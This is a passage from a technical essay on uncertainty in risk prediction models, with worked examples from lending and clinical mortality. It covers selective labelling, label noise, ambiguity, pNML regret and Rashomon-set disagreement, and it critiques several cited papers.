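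A different problem arises when a loan officer uses information the model doesn't have. Suppose half of the small group's applicants have a 10% risk and the other half a 30% risk, and the officer can tell them apart in interviews but records nothing. If the officer approves only the safer half, the model will estimate the group's risk at 10%, when it is actually 20%. After 1,600 such loans, regret would be about 0.00006, so the prediction would look very stable despite being wrong. Collecting more labels in the same way would reduce regret further without correcting the estimate.

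The lender can avoid both problems by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 3, as before, a loan to someone with a 30% risk of default loses 0.2 units on average, so sixteen such loans would lose about 3.2 units. If the group's true risk turns out to be 20%, the same loans would earn about 3.2 units, and the lender would discover that it had been refusing profitable customers.

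Medicine has less room to collect labels this way. A hospital can't withhold a treatment that works just to find out what would have happened without it. Treatment also changes the outcome, so if a patient took statins and had no heart attack, the original risk may still have been high. A hospital can more easily randomize who gets an extra test, if the test is safe.

Choosing which cases to label also distorts averages computed from the new data. Suppose the large group makes up 96% of applicants and has a 10% default risk, while the small group makes up 4% and has a 30% risk. The overall default rate is 10.8%. If the lender collects 100 labels from each group, the default rate in its new data will be 20%. The lender can correct this by weighting each label by its group's share of applicants divided by that group's share of the new data. The weights are 1.92 for the large group and 0.08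 for the small one, and the weighted average is again 10.8%.

The weighted estimate is less precise than one from 200 labels chosen at random, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points rather than 2.2. Weighting also requires that every applicant had some chance of being selected and that the lender knows that chance. It cannot correct for a group that the lender always refused. It is therefore worth recording each applicant's chance of selection at the time, and keeping a separate random sample to check calibration and selective error.

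If the model has the right form and the lender chose people only by their recorded features, the lender can usually fit the model without weights, because each label still has the right probability given that person's features. If the form is wrong, the fit depends on which people the lender chose. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved pattern will follow whichever part of the curve has the most data.

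Estimating regret also becomes harder, because Algorithm 1 redraws the labels but keeps the same people. If early outcomes determined whom the lender approved later, different early labels would have led to different borrowers. To include this variation, each run would have to simulate the lender's choices again from the beginning.

### When to stop

In *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) tested a stopping rule for data collection. They started with 100 patients, added 50 at a time, and refitted the model after each batch. They stopped when, for two batches in a row, the predictions were at most slightly too extreme and the model ranked its training patients only slightly better than it would rank new ones. Requiring two passes reduces the chance of stopping because of one lucky batch. The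 median stopping point was 450 patients for a model of ovarian cancer and 850 for a model of coronary artery disease. With a stricter limit on the ranking measure, the medians rose to 500 and 1,500.

This rule only checks performance across all patients, so it could stop while predictions for a rare group are still unstable. A good average is not enough even for the overall measures. In an example from *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), 300 patients would give an acceptable calibration slope on average, but the slope would vary widely between samples. The paper suggests choosing a sample size that gives an 80% chance of acceptable performance. Riley and colleagues' simulation framework allows targets for individuals, such as a 90% chance that a randomly selected person has less than a 5% chance of falling on the wrong side of the threshold.

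Estimated regret can be far too low when few members of a group have defaulted, so a lender should not stop collecting labels just because the estimate has fallen below a target. It is safer to calculate regret as if the group's risk were at the decision threshold, where an error is most likely to change the decision. At a risk of 25%, regret is 0.1875/n. To reduce the standard deviation to 4 percentage points, the small group would need about 117 records, however many of its members have defaulted so far. If the model doesn't divide people into groups, the lender can use the effective sample size in place of n.

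The lender also has to ask whether that much precision is worth paying for. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) measures how much a model could still improve by comparing it with one that gives the correct risks. The measure is net benefit, which counts correctly treated patients and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary treatment. For a model that predicts death after a heart attack, built from 1,000 patients and used with a 2% threshold, the gain in net benefit was 0.0006, compared with 0.0011 for the correct risks. The difference of 0.0005 is equivalent to correctly treating five more patients in every 10,000 with no increase in unnecessary treatment.

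The lender can make a similar comparison using the maximum regret from Manski's approach, which is the largest expected loss per applicant over all possible risks. With the lender's payoffs, it is roughly 0.29/√n once a group has a few dozen records. One more label lowers it by about 0.15/n^1.5 for every future applicant in the group. If each exploratory loan costs 0.2 units and the lender counts the benefit to one year of applicants, another label stops being worth its cost at about 43 records for the small group and about 370 for the large group. The large group's 400 records are therefore already enough.

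At 43 records, the small group's maximum regret is about 0.045 units per applicant. This is less than the 0.05 units a loan officer's review costs, so sending these applicants for review would no longer be worthwhile either. If the lender expects to use the model for several years, it should collect more labels before stopping.

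## What changes when the recorded labels may be wrong?

So far the lender has known who defaulted and who repaid. Hospitals are often less sure of their records, because doctors miss diagnoses, tests fail and radiologists disagree about the same scan. Label noise means that some recorded labels differ from the true ones.

Collecting more records does not correct for wrong labels. Suppose 30% of a group default, but the lender wrongly records 40% of those defaults as repayments. The default rate in its data will be about 18%. With 10,000 records, predictive regret is tiny, yet the lender approves a group it should refuse under its 25% threshold. If the lender knew it was missing 40% of defaults, it could divide 18% by 0.6 and recover the true 30%. But dividing by 0.6 multiplies the variance by 1/0.36, so predictive regret with n records would be about 0.41/n, compared with 0.21/n for correct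 labels. The lender would need about twice as many records for an equally stable prediction.

Nagaraj and colleagues studied what label noise does to individual predictions, especially those that are wrong but look right.

### Label-noise regret

A flip is an error in one person's label, such as a death recorded as a survival. A noise draw lists all the flips in a dataset, with a 1 for each wrong label and a 0 for each correct one. Only one noise draw actually happened, and nobody knows which. A noise model gives the chance of each flip, which can depend on different things:

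| Noise model | What the chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | A rapid test with a fixed failure rate |
| Class-level | The true label | X-ray diagnosis, where some diseases are harder to recognise |
| Group-level | The true label and the person's group | Dementia diagnosis, where error rates differ by race |
| Instance-level | The true label and all the features | Laboratory experiments that each have their own error rate |

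An anticipated mistake is a prediction that looks wrong, usually because it differs from the recorded label. A true mistake is a prediction that differs from the true label. Label-noise regret is 1 for a person when exactly one of these occurs, and 0 otherwise. It is 1 if a wrong prediction matches a wrong record, which Nagaraj and colleagues call overreliance, and also if a correct prediction looks wrong because the record is wrong.

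With yes-or-no labels, a wrong record produces one of these two results whatever the model predicts, and a correct record never does. Label-noise regret is therefore 1 exactly when the recorded label is wrong, and its expected value is the chance that the label is wrong, given what the record shows (Nagaraj and colleagues, Proposition 3). Changing the model cannot lower this regret as long as people judge its predictions against the same records.

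### The chance that a label is wrong

Bayes' rule gives this chance. Let π be the share of people whose true label is 1, a the chance that a true 1 appears as a 0, and b the chance that a true 0 appears as a 1. A recorded 0 is either a true 1 with an error, which has probability πa, or a true 0 without one, which has probability (1 − π)(1 − b). So

P(wrong | recorded 0) = πa / [πa + (1 − π)(1 − b)].

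For a recorded 1, the same argument gives

P(wrong | recorded 1) = (1 − π)b / [(1 − π)b + π(1 − a)].

In the paper's formula for a recorded 0, the first term of the denominator is πb, which appears to be an error for πa. If half of all cases are positive and 40% of positives are missed, with no false positives, the chance that a case recorded as 0 is actually positive is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, but the printed formula gives 40%.

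Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of those who have it. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and the test misses 10 of them. Of the 910 negative results, 10 (1.1%) are wrong, while all 90 positive results are right. Label-noise regret is 1 for 10 patients, or 1% of the total.

They also count everyone whose label could be wrong, a measure they call susceptibility. Here that is 910 patients, or 91%. They argue that this heavily undermines screening, because anyone with a negative result may still have the disease. That claim seems too strong, since a negative result lowers a patient's risk from 10% to 1.1%. Susceptibility also counts a patient with a 1.1% chance of a wrong label the same as one with a 40% chance, so it is a poor measure of how much harm the noise could do.

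### Why noise-corrected training does not help

Noise-corrected training, or hedging, changes the loss so that, averaged over possible flips, it equals the loss on the true labels. Nagaraj and colleagues used a version that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013. Write ℓ(f, y) for the loss when the model predicts f and the label is y. If only positives can have wrong labels, a recorded 0 keeps its ordinary loss and a recorded 1 gets

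[ℓ(f, 1) − aℓ(f, 0)]/(1 − a).

A true 1 is recorded as a 1 with probability 1 − a and as a 0 with probability a. Its average loss is therefore ℓ(f, 1) − aℓ(f, 0) + aℓ(f, 0) = ℓ(f, 1), the loss for a correctly recorded 1.

Suppose 100 patients have identical features and 60 of them die, but the hospital records 24 of those deaths as survivals. The data then show 36 deaths and 64 survivals. A model that ignores the noise predicts survival for everyone, because most records show survival. If each wrong prediction has a loss of 1, correcting for the noise gives a total loss of 36/0.6 = 60 for predicting survival and 64 − 36 × 0.4/0.6 = 40 for predicting death, so the noise-corrected model predicts death.

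| Training | Prediction | Apparent mistakes | True mistakes | Wrong but looks right | Right but looks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the noise | Survival | 36 | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| Noise-corrected | Death | 64 | 40 | 0 | 24 |

Noise-corrected training prevents 20 mistakes, but label-noise regret is 24 with or without it, because the hospital still doesn't know which 24 records are wrong. The correction matters to patients, since the uncorrected model would miss people who are going to die. But a doctor who checks the corrected model against records that include these errors will trust it too little.

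According to Proposition 4 in the paper, noise-corrected training amounts to training on the most likely correction of each label. The example contradicts this. Each recorded survivor has a 24/64, or 37.5%, chance of having died, so the most likely correction leaves every label unchanged, and a model trained on those labels would predict survival. The proof fails because it lets the model give different predictions for people with identical features. The conclusion about regret follows from the definition without this proposition.

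### The study of five clinical datasets

Nagaraj and colleagues measured these effects on five datasets about patient deaths. Two, from the intensive-care databases eICU and MIMIC-III, cover cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood. The other three cover lung cancer, deaths in intensive care, and seriously ill hospital patients (the SUPPORT study). The researchers treated the existing labels as true, then changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on 80% of each dataset, with and without noise correction.

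The table shows the results for logistic regression at 40% noise. The error rates are for the training cases, judged against the true labels.

| Dataset | Cases | Error, noise ignored | Error, noise-corrected | Label-noise regret, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, eICU | 3,456 | 41.0% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Shock, MIMIC-III | 15,254 | 34.9% | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 43.0% | 31.1% | 19.7% |
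| Intensive-care deaths | 20,334 | 33.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% |
| SUPPORT | 9,696 | 44.2% | 33.9% | 19.6% |

Noise correction lowered the error rate considerably here, but at 5% noise it changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and in the SUPPORT data it raised the rate slightly.

Label-noise regret was about 2.5% at 5% noise, 10% at 20% noise and 20% at 40% noise, for both the neural networks and the logistic regressions. The match was guaranteed, because label-noise regret is the share of labels that Nagaraj and colleagues changed. They nevertheless say this result confirms Proposition 3.

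The share of wrong labels also depends on how many cases are positive. The results imply that about half were positive, but the paper's appendix gives death rates of 16.9% for the lung cancer data and 12.8% for the intensive-care data. At those rates, 40% noise would make only about 7% and 5% of labels wrong, respectively.

The highest overreliance figure discussed in the paper's text is 23.4%, for lung cancer at 40% noise without correction. The paper defines overreliance as a share of all predictions, but that share cannot exceed label-noise regret, which was 19.7%. The figure instead matches the share of wrong predictions among those that looked right. The model was wrong for 43.0% of patients but looked wrong for only 30.0%. With 19.7% of labels wrong, that 13.0-point gap means about 16.4% of all predictions were wrong but looked right, and about 3.4% were right but looked wrong. Dividing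 16.4% by the 70% of predictions that looked right gives 23.4%, so nearly one in four of the predictions a doctor would have taken as correct was wrong.

According to the paper's appendix, everyone in the dataset had lung cancer, and the outcome was death within five years. These people were therefore patients who died, although both the model's prediction and the altered record indicated survival. The paper instead describes them as cancer patients whom the model classified as cancer-free.

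With noise correction, overreliance fell to 11.3% of the predictions that looked right, or about 7% of all predictions. Correct predictions that looked wrong rose from about 3% to about 13% of all predictions.

The harm also depended on the random draw of label noise. Nagaraj and colleagues repeated the study with five noise draws. For neural networks trained on the eICU data at 40% noise without correction, the error rate ranged from 27.1% to 38.6% across the draws. Random variation in training may explain part of this range.

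### Ambiguity

Nobody can observe label-noise regret for one person without the true label. Nagaraj and colleagues therefore propose an estimate called ambiguity, which they calculate as follows:

1. Use the noise model to calculate the chance that each label is wrong.
2. Flip each label at random with that chance.
3. Discard the result if the share of flipped labels is too far from the expected share, by default more than 10% above or below it.
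4. Train a model on the corrected labels and compare each of its predictions with the corrected label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. A person's ambiguity is the share of models whose prediction differs from the corrected label.

This resembles the parametric bootstrap, but the new labels come from the recorded labels and the noise model, not from the predicted probabilities.

The check in step 3 avoids retraining models on atypical corrections, but it can be too strict when errors are rare. In the screening example, the expected number of wrong negative results is 10. The default setting keeps only corrections with exactly 10 flips, about one in eight of all corrections. The retrained models would then leave out most of the uncertainty about how many patients the test missed.

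Proposition 5 links ambiguity to the chance q that a label is wrong. If a model errs on a person's true label with probability e, then

ambiguity = e + (1 − 2e)q.

With e at 20%, raising q from 0 to 29% raises ambiguity from 20% to 37%. So if two people have the same e, and it is below one half, the one whose label is more likely to be wrong has higher ambiguity. But e varies from person to person and can affect ambiguity more than q does. The next table assumes that half of all cases are positive, that 40% of positives and no negatives have wrong labels, and that all the retrained models agree.

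| Recorded label | Models' prediction | Chance the label is wrong | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | Negative | 29% | 29% |
| Negative | Positive | 29% | 71% |
| Positive | Negative | 0% | 100% |

The last row, which covers patients whose deaths the models fail to predict, has the highest ambiguity even though the label is certainly correct. A hospital that used ambiguity to find wrong labels would start with records that need no correction.

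The 29% in the table is also an average over everyone with a negative label. If a patient's true risk is 5%, the chance that a negative label is wrong is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.95), or about 2%. If the risk is 90%, the chance is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.10), or about 78%. A hospital could use predicted risks to tell these patients apart, but the predictions would have to come from a noise-corrected model that the hospital trusts.

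### Three uses and their results

Nagaraj and colleagues tried their method on three tasks. In each, they compared it with ranking cases by the model's predicted probability.

| Task | Data | Share dropped or abstained on | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the training data | MIMIC-III shock, 40% noise | 20% of training cases | Test error down 14.9% |
| Abstain on new patients | MIMIC-III shock, 20% noise | 40% of patients | Selective error down 6.6%, label-noise regret down 5.9% |
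| Choose experiments | DNA enhancers | 20% of experiments | Hit rate up 10.7% |

The paper doesn't state whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. They are probably in percentage points, because elsewhere it describes a drop in error from 33.2% to 19.4% as "over 13%", which is correct only in points. If the comparison method had a test error of 30%, for example, a drop of 14.9 points would leave 15.1%, while a relative drop of 14.9% would leave 25.5%.

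For the first task, the researchers removed the training cases with the highest ambiguity and trained the final model on the rest. Ambiguity was better than predicted probability for choosing which cases to drop, but this result doesn't show that dropping cases is better than correcting the loss. In the main study, noise correction cut the error on the same dataset from 34.9% to 20.1% without discarding any cases.

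For the second task, ambiguity had an advantage over predicted probability because it also used a cheap, noisy label for each new patient. At 20% noise, with half of the cases positive, that label is wrong for only about 10% of patients. The logistic regressions in the main study were wrong for 20% to 25% of the training cases at the same noise level. A hospital with such a label could make fewer mistakes by using it instead of the model. It would do better still by combining the label with the model's predicted risk through Bayes' rule, as above.

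A lender can't get such a label, because there is no cheap way to find out early whether an applicant will repay. It would need a score that depends only on the features. For the third task, Nagaraj and colleagues provide such a score, called disagreement, which is the share of retrained models whose prediction differs from that of the model in use.

One study used disagreement to choose experiments that look for enhancers, segments of DNA that increase gene activity. It trained a logistic regression on 13 features per experiment and abstained where disagreement was high. The hit rate is the model's recall for successful experiments, so it leaves out the cost of running experiments that fail. The dataset has only 992 experiments, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

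The noise model for this task is also doubtful. It uses each experiment's p-value as the chance that the experiment would look successful if there were no real effect. But that chance is the significance threshold, commonly 5%, and a p-value alone doesn't determine how likely a positive label is to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are real enhancers and the experiments detect 40 of them. About 48 of the other 950 would pass a 5% threshold by chance, so more than half of the positive labels would be wrong. The noise model also leaves out real enhancers that the experiments miss, 10 in this example.

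Retrained models can agree even when many labels and predictions are wrong. In the example of 100 patients with identical features, 60 die but only 36 have recorded deaths. If each recorded survival has a 29% chance of being wrong, about one retrained model in ten would predict survival and the rest would predict death. With 10,000 such patients, practically all would predict death. Disagreement would then be close to zero, although 24% of the labels and 40% of the predictions would still be wrong.

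### When the noise model is wrong

All these methods assume that the noise model is right, and the recorded labels alone can't confirm that. If 36 of 100 similar patients have recorded deaths, then 60 died if the hospital fails to record 40% of deaths, 45 died if it fails to record 20%, and 36 died if it records them all. Death is the more likely outcome in the first case, and survival is more likely in the other two.

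Nagaraj and colleagues suggest comparing the noise model with error rates estimated from the data, which requires further assumptions. They also suggest assuming a higher noise rate to be safe, but this is not always more cautious. If the hospital assumes it misses 40% of deaths when it really misses 20%, it will predict death for all 100 patients, although 55 of them would survive, and it may give those 55 risky treatment they don't need.

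They also suggest widening the tolerance in step 3. This keeps more of the corrections that vary around the assumed rate, but it doesn't change that rate, so it can't make up for assuming 20% when the true rate is 40%.

An audit is more reliable. Suppose 30% of a hospital's records are labeled positive and those labels are always right. The hospital rechecks 200 randomly chosen negatives and finds that 57 (28.5%) are wrong. This implies that about half of all cases are positive and that the hospital misses about 40% of the positive cases, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 45% for the share missed. If doctors miss the condition more often in some groups, each group needs its own audit.

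### Which records should be rechecked?

An audit also corrects the labels it covers, but most of the labels checked in a random audit were already right. Nagaraj and colleagues mention relabelling as a use for ambiguity, though they tested only dropping cases. Earlier work studied how to choose records to relabel.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) proposes spending most of the budget on labelling new cases once and the rest on rechecking the labels most likely to be wrong. In its setup, annotators label 10,000 cases, then label 1,000 of them twice more, and the majority label is kept. One way to choose those 1,000 is to pick the cases with the largest model loss.

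The benefit of relabeling depends on how well the cases are selected. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, 1,000 randomly chosen cases contain about 200 wrong labels. Adding two more labels to each case would correct about 128 of those errors and introduce about 32 new ones, for a net gain of 96. If half of the 1,000 selected cases had wrong labels, adding two more labels to each would correct about 320 errors and introduce about 20, for a net gain of 300.

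*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes a procedure that collects new labels for one record at a time and stops as soon as a majority forms. If the first new label agrees with the original, a third label can't change the majority, so it isn't collected. With half of the original labels wrong, this takes about 1,500 new labels for 1,000 records, instead of the 2,000 needed to collect two for every record. The procedure also updates the model at regular intervals, which can change the order of the remaining records.

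Flagging records for rechecking when the model's prediction differs from the recorded label can fail badly if the model was trained on the same errors. In the lung cancer data at 40% noise, the model without noise correction flagged only about 17% of the wrong labels. About 11% of the labels it flagged were wrong, compared with about 20% in a random selection. The noise-corrected model flagged about 64% of the wrong labels, and about 34% of the labels it flagged were wrong. A hospital should therefore correct for noise before using a model to choose records to recheck. It should also recheck some records at random, because even the corrected model missed over a third of the wrong labels.

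The hospital must also decide who rechecks the labels. *Active Learning for Noisy Data Streams Using Weak and Strong Labelers* (2020) aims to send the most informative cases to an expensive, reliable labeller and the rest to a cheaper one. The cheaper labeller answers a limited number of questions per case about whether a suggested label is right, starting with the label the model ranks as most likely. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) first separates labels that are probably correct from those that may not be. An expert then relabels selected images from the doubtful set in batches, and the model is retrained after each batch.

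More opinions help only if the labellers make different mistakes. If a tumour doesn't show up on a scan, three radiologists will all miss it, and the hospital will need a biopsy or a later scan to correct the label.

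## How does predictive regret differ from other measures of uncertainty?

Uncertainty about a prediction can come from chance in the outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty) or from a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). Regret behaves like epistemic uncertainty because it falls in proportion to 1/n as the lender adds records, although George and colleagues describe it as aleatoric and unavoidable.

As the comparison with Chow's rule showed, the expected squared error on a group's next borrower is the unavoidable error, p(1 − p), plus predictive regret, p(1 − p)/n. In the lender's small group, the unavoidable error is 0.16 and comes from chance in the next borrower's outcome. Predictive regret is 0.01 and comes from chance in past borrowers' outcomes, which averages out as the lender collects more records.

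Regret therefore arises from chance, but more data can reduce it. George and colleagues call regret unavoidable because a person's probability can't be inferred from a single label. This is true of a fixed dataset, whose labels can't be redrawn, but new borrowers with similar features provide further draws from about the same probability. In the mortgage model that George and colleagues trained on nearly 10 million loans, estimated regret was below 0.0001 for 98% of loans, even though missed payments still depended partly on chance. A lender deciding whether to collect more data should therefore treat regret as epistemic.

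The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on which features the lender records. George and colleagues claim only that a reasonable number of extra features would not determine outcomes, not that outcomes are truly random. Suppose half the small group has a 10% risk and the other half a 30% risk, and the lender starts recording a feature that separates them. The average chance term falls from 0.16 to 0.15, but average regret rises from 0.01 to about 0.019 because each half has only eight records, so the total error hardly changes. With 400 records in the group, the same feature would lower the total error from 0.160 to 0.151.

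Predictive regret measures only part of epistemic uncertainty, since a model that ignores its training data has zero regret. Other measures cover some of what regret leaves out.

### Refitting with each possible outcome

Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, proposed a method called predictive normalized maximum likelihood, or pNML. It leaves the old labels alone and varies the label of the new applicant:

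1. Add the applicant to the training data as a default, refit the model, and note the probability it gives to default.
2. Add the applicant as a repayment instead, refit, and note the probability it gives to repayment.
3. Add these two probabilities to get K, which is at least 1 because each refit leans towards the label it received.
4. Divide each probability by K to get the pNML prediction. The pNML regret is log K.

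"Regret" here has its online-learning sense, not Manski's sense of lost welfare. Fogel and Feder compare the prediction with that of a "genie", a reference model fitted to the training data plus the applicant's true outcome. They score both by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the actual outcome, and regret is the difference between the two scores. The pNML prediction has a log loss exactly log K above the genie's, whichever outcome occurs. Any other prediction assigns a lower probability to at least one outcome and has higher regret if that outcome occurs, so pNML has the smallest possible worst-case regret. This argument does not assume that outcomes follow a probability distribution.

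The calculation is simple for a group of borrowers with identical features. Suppose none of the small group's 16 members defaulted. Adding the applicant as a default and refitting the model gives default a probability of 1/17. Adding the applicant as a repayment instead gives repayment a probability of 17/17. Dividing each probability by their sum, 18/17, gives the pNML prediction, which is a 1/18 chance of default, or 5.6%. The regret is the log of that sum, or about 0.057.

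In general, if k of n members defaulted, the two probabilities are (k + 1)/(n + 1) and (n − k + 1)/(n + 1). Their sum is (n + 2)/(n + 1), so k drops out:

pNML regret = log((n + 2)/(n + 1)).

The predicted risk is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This formula, called Laplace's rule, gives the default rate after adding one imaginary default and one imaginary repayment to the records.

| Training members | Defaults | Estimated predictive regret | pNML regret | pNML prediction |
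|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.057 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 3 | 0.0095 | 0.057 | 22.2% |
| 16 | 8 | 0.0156 | 0.057 | 50.0% |
| 400 | 80 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 20.1% |

The top row shows the main advantage of pNML. Estimated predictive regret is zero when nobody in a small group has defaulted, but pNML regret is as high as for any other group of 16. A lender could use the pNML prediction in Algorithm 1. Redrawing this group's labels with a 5.6% risk instead of zero would give an estimated regret of about 0.0033, or a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The prediction would then no longer look certain, though the estimated standard deviation would still be below the true 10 points.

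For logistic regression, predictive regret is roughly pNML regret multiplied by p(1 − p) when the effective sample size, n_eff, is large. Adding the applicant and taking one Newton step gives a pNML regret of about log((n_eff + 2)/(n_eff + 1)). When n_eff is large, this is close to 1/n_eff, while predictive regret is about p(1 − p)/n_eff.

That factor can reverse the ranking of two groups. A group of 16 with a 2% risk has a predictive regret of 0.0012, lower than the 0.005 of a group of 50 with a 50% risk. But its pNML regret is higher, at 0.057 against 0.019. A lender would look first at the group of 50 if it wants stable probabilities, and at the group of 16 if it wants to find applicants from groups with little data.

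Fogel and Feder also simulated a model with one probability below a cutoff and another above it, like a decision tree with a single question. Regret was highest for new cases near the cutoff, because one more label there could move the cutoff. With more data, this region shrank and regret elsewhere fell roughly as 1/n. So pNML captures some of the instability caused by changes in a tree's structure, but only as much as a single label can cause.

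Roos and Rissanen proposed the same prediction in 2008 as a simpler version of a method for predicting whole sequences. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) describes related methods that still work when earlier outcomes influence which cases come next, such as when a lender's past results determine whom it approves.

Without a formula, pNML requires two refits for every applicant. Algorithm 1 requires perhaps 300 refits, but the lender can reuse them for everyone, so it takes fewer refits in total after about 150 applicants.

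### Unfamiliar inputs

pNML regret is high where similar training cases are scarce, so it can help detect inputs unlike the training data. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bibas, Feder and Hassner, 2021) applies this idea to image classifiers. Exact pNML would require refitting a 100-class network 100 times per image, so the paper leaves the trained network unchanged and derives a formula for the effect of refitting only its last layer.

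The percentages here are the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. For a network trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the network's own confidence gave 82.6%, and pNML regret raised this to 96.2%. Regret helped stronger detectors much less. One rose from 97.3% to 98.4% on the same task, and another, tested with a different network, fell from 96.5% to 96.4%.

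This method can miss an unfamiliar input when the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes and only one training case resembles the input. The last-layer formula gives a regret of 0.16 if the network gives each class 50%, but only about 0.001 if it gives one class 99.9999%. In the lender's groups, the predicted risk did not affect pNML regret, because the prediction came entirely from people with identical features. But a model that extrapolates can be very confident about a case unlike any it has seen, and one more label then barely changes its prediction. Predictive regret has the same weakness, because the formula for Q multiplies leverage by p²(1 − p)².

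### Models that can fit any label

pNML regret can become useless in a model with more parameters than training cases, because such a model can often fit the new case perfectly whatever its label. For a yes-or-no outcome, each refit then gives its own label a probability of 1, so K is 2 and regret is log 2, or 0.69, for every applicant. A numerical outcome has infinitely many possible labels, all fitted equally well, so regret is infinite.

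When a model memorises its training labels, Algorithm 1 estimates zero regret, while pNML gives the highest possible regret. The pNML result is safer, but it doesn't help the lender choose between applicants.

Bibas (2024) studied ways to keep the regret finite in linear regression in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*. With fewer features than cases, pNML regret is log(1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x), where X holds the training features. This formula fails when there are more features than cases, because X′X then has no inverse. Adding a penalty λ on large weights replaces X′X with X′X + λI, which is always invertible.

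The lender would then have to justify its choice of λ. For an input of length 1 in a direction that no training case covers, the formula gives log(1 + 1/λ). This is 4.6 when λ is 0.01 and 0.69 when λ is 1, although the lender knows equally little about the input in both cases. When Bibas fitted a curve to three points, a stronger penalty lowered regret everywhere.

Another remedy limits which models the genie may use. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and Bibas allows only those no longer than the shortest of them. Refitting with a new case (x, y) changes the squared length of the shortest solution by

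(y − ŷ)²/‖x⊥‖²,

where ŷ is the existing prediction and x⊥ is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the training data. If x⊥ has length 0.1, a label one unit away from the prediction adds 100 to the squared length. If x⊥ has length 1, it adds only 1. In the first case, only labels close to the prediction are compatible with small weights, so regret is low. This is reasonable if small weights really are more plausible, but the data can't confirm that.

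Bibas also studied a version called luckiness, which allows higher regret for models with large weights instead of excluding them. For unfamiliar inputs, this version moves the prediction towards zero.

More recent theory supports limiting the set of models, but also shows that pNML regret can be low when every model in the set is wrong. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) show that, under certain conditions, the worst-case regret is about the same whether the true distribution lies inside or outside the set. A smaller set therefore lowers regret even if it excludes the truth, because regret compares the prediction only with the best model in the set. If a lender's model had to give all 416 borrowers the same risk, pNML regret would be only 0.0024, even if the small group's true risk were 60%.

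Bibas also used pNML to choose which images to label when training classifiers, picking those whose labels would most reduce regret on the test cases. He reports matching the accuracy of leading methods with 25% fewer labels. His approach is closer to minimizing total regret than to labelling the case with the highest regret first.

### Estimating how wrong the model is

Predictive regret measures how much retrained models vary, but a lender may care more about how wrong its current model is. *DEUP* (2021), by Lahlou and colleagues, estimates this directly as excess risk, the model's error beyond that of an ideal predictor. Franc and Paplham's abstention rule also relies on excess risk. To estimate it, the lender trains a second model to predict the first model's loss on held-out cases, then subtracts an estimate of the loss due to chance.

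Excess risk includes errors that predictive regret does not measure. If a model predicts 50% for everyone and the true risk is 20%, its expected squared error is 0.25. A perfect model would have an error of 0.16, so the excess risk is 0.09, but predictive regret is zero.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) shows that DEUP is a special case of a formula that averages over many possible models. DEUP puts all the weight on one model, which makes sense when the lender wants to know about the model it uses.

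Excess risk is hard to estimate because the lender has to subtract the loss due to chance, which for a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), and p is the true risk the lender is trying to find. Suppose the true risk is 20%. A model that predicts 10% and one that predicts 30% both have an expected squared error of 0.17 and an excess risk of 0.01. If the lender estimates the loss due to chance from each model's own prediction, it subtracts 0.09 for the first model and 0.21 for the second, and gets excess risks of 0.08 and −0.04.

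Without the subtraction, the lender would measure the total expected error, which is also high for groups whose odds are even and well estimated.

Small groups also have too few held-out cases to estimate the average squared error precisely. For the model that predicts 30%, the squared error on a single borrower has a standard deviation of 0.16. Estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.005, half the excess risk, requires about 1,000 held-out borrowers from the group. A lender with that many could use them to estimate the group's risk directly.

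### Disagreement among near-equal models

How much the models in a Rashomon set disagree depends heavily on how much extra error the lender tolerates. Suppose about 20% of the borrowers in each group defaulted, and the lender accepts any model whose average log loss is within 0.001 of the best. The prediction for the small group can then move by about 9 percentage points in either direction, and the prediction for the large group by about 2 points. These are close to the standard deviations from predictive regret, which are 10 and 2 points.

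Under a fixed tolerance, near-equal models can continue to disagree even when there is enough data to estimate the risk very precisely. With 100 times as many borrowers in each group, the standard deviation for the small group falls from 10 points to 1, but the near-equal models still differ by about 9 points either way because the small group's share of the average loss hasn't changed.

A very flexible set of models causes a related problem. George and colleagues point out that it is often trivial to build a model that performs almost as well as the original but gives one person a different prediction. If the set includes such models, models with nearly equal performance will disagree about everyone, and the measure no longer distinguishes one person from another.

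Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose making the models agree. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, works as follows:

1. Find the two models that disagree most on a validation set, which holds labelled cases kept apart from training.
2. Collect the validation cases where one model's prediction exceeds the other's by more than a set amount.
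3. Check which model fits the labels of those cases worse.
4. Move that model's predictions towards the labels and the average prediction of all the models.
5. Apply the same correction to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction, then return to step 1.

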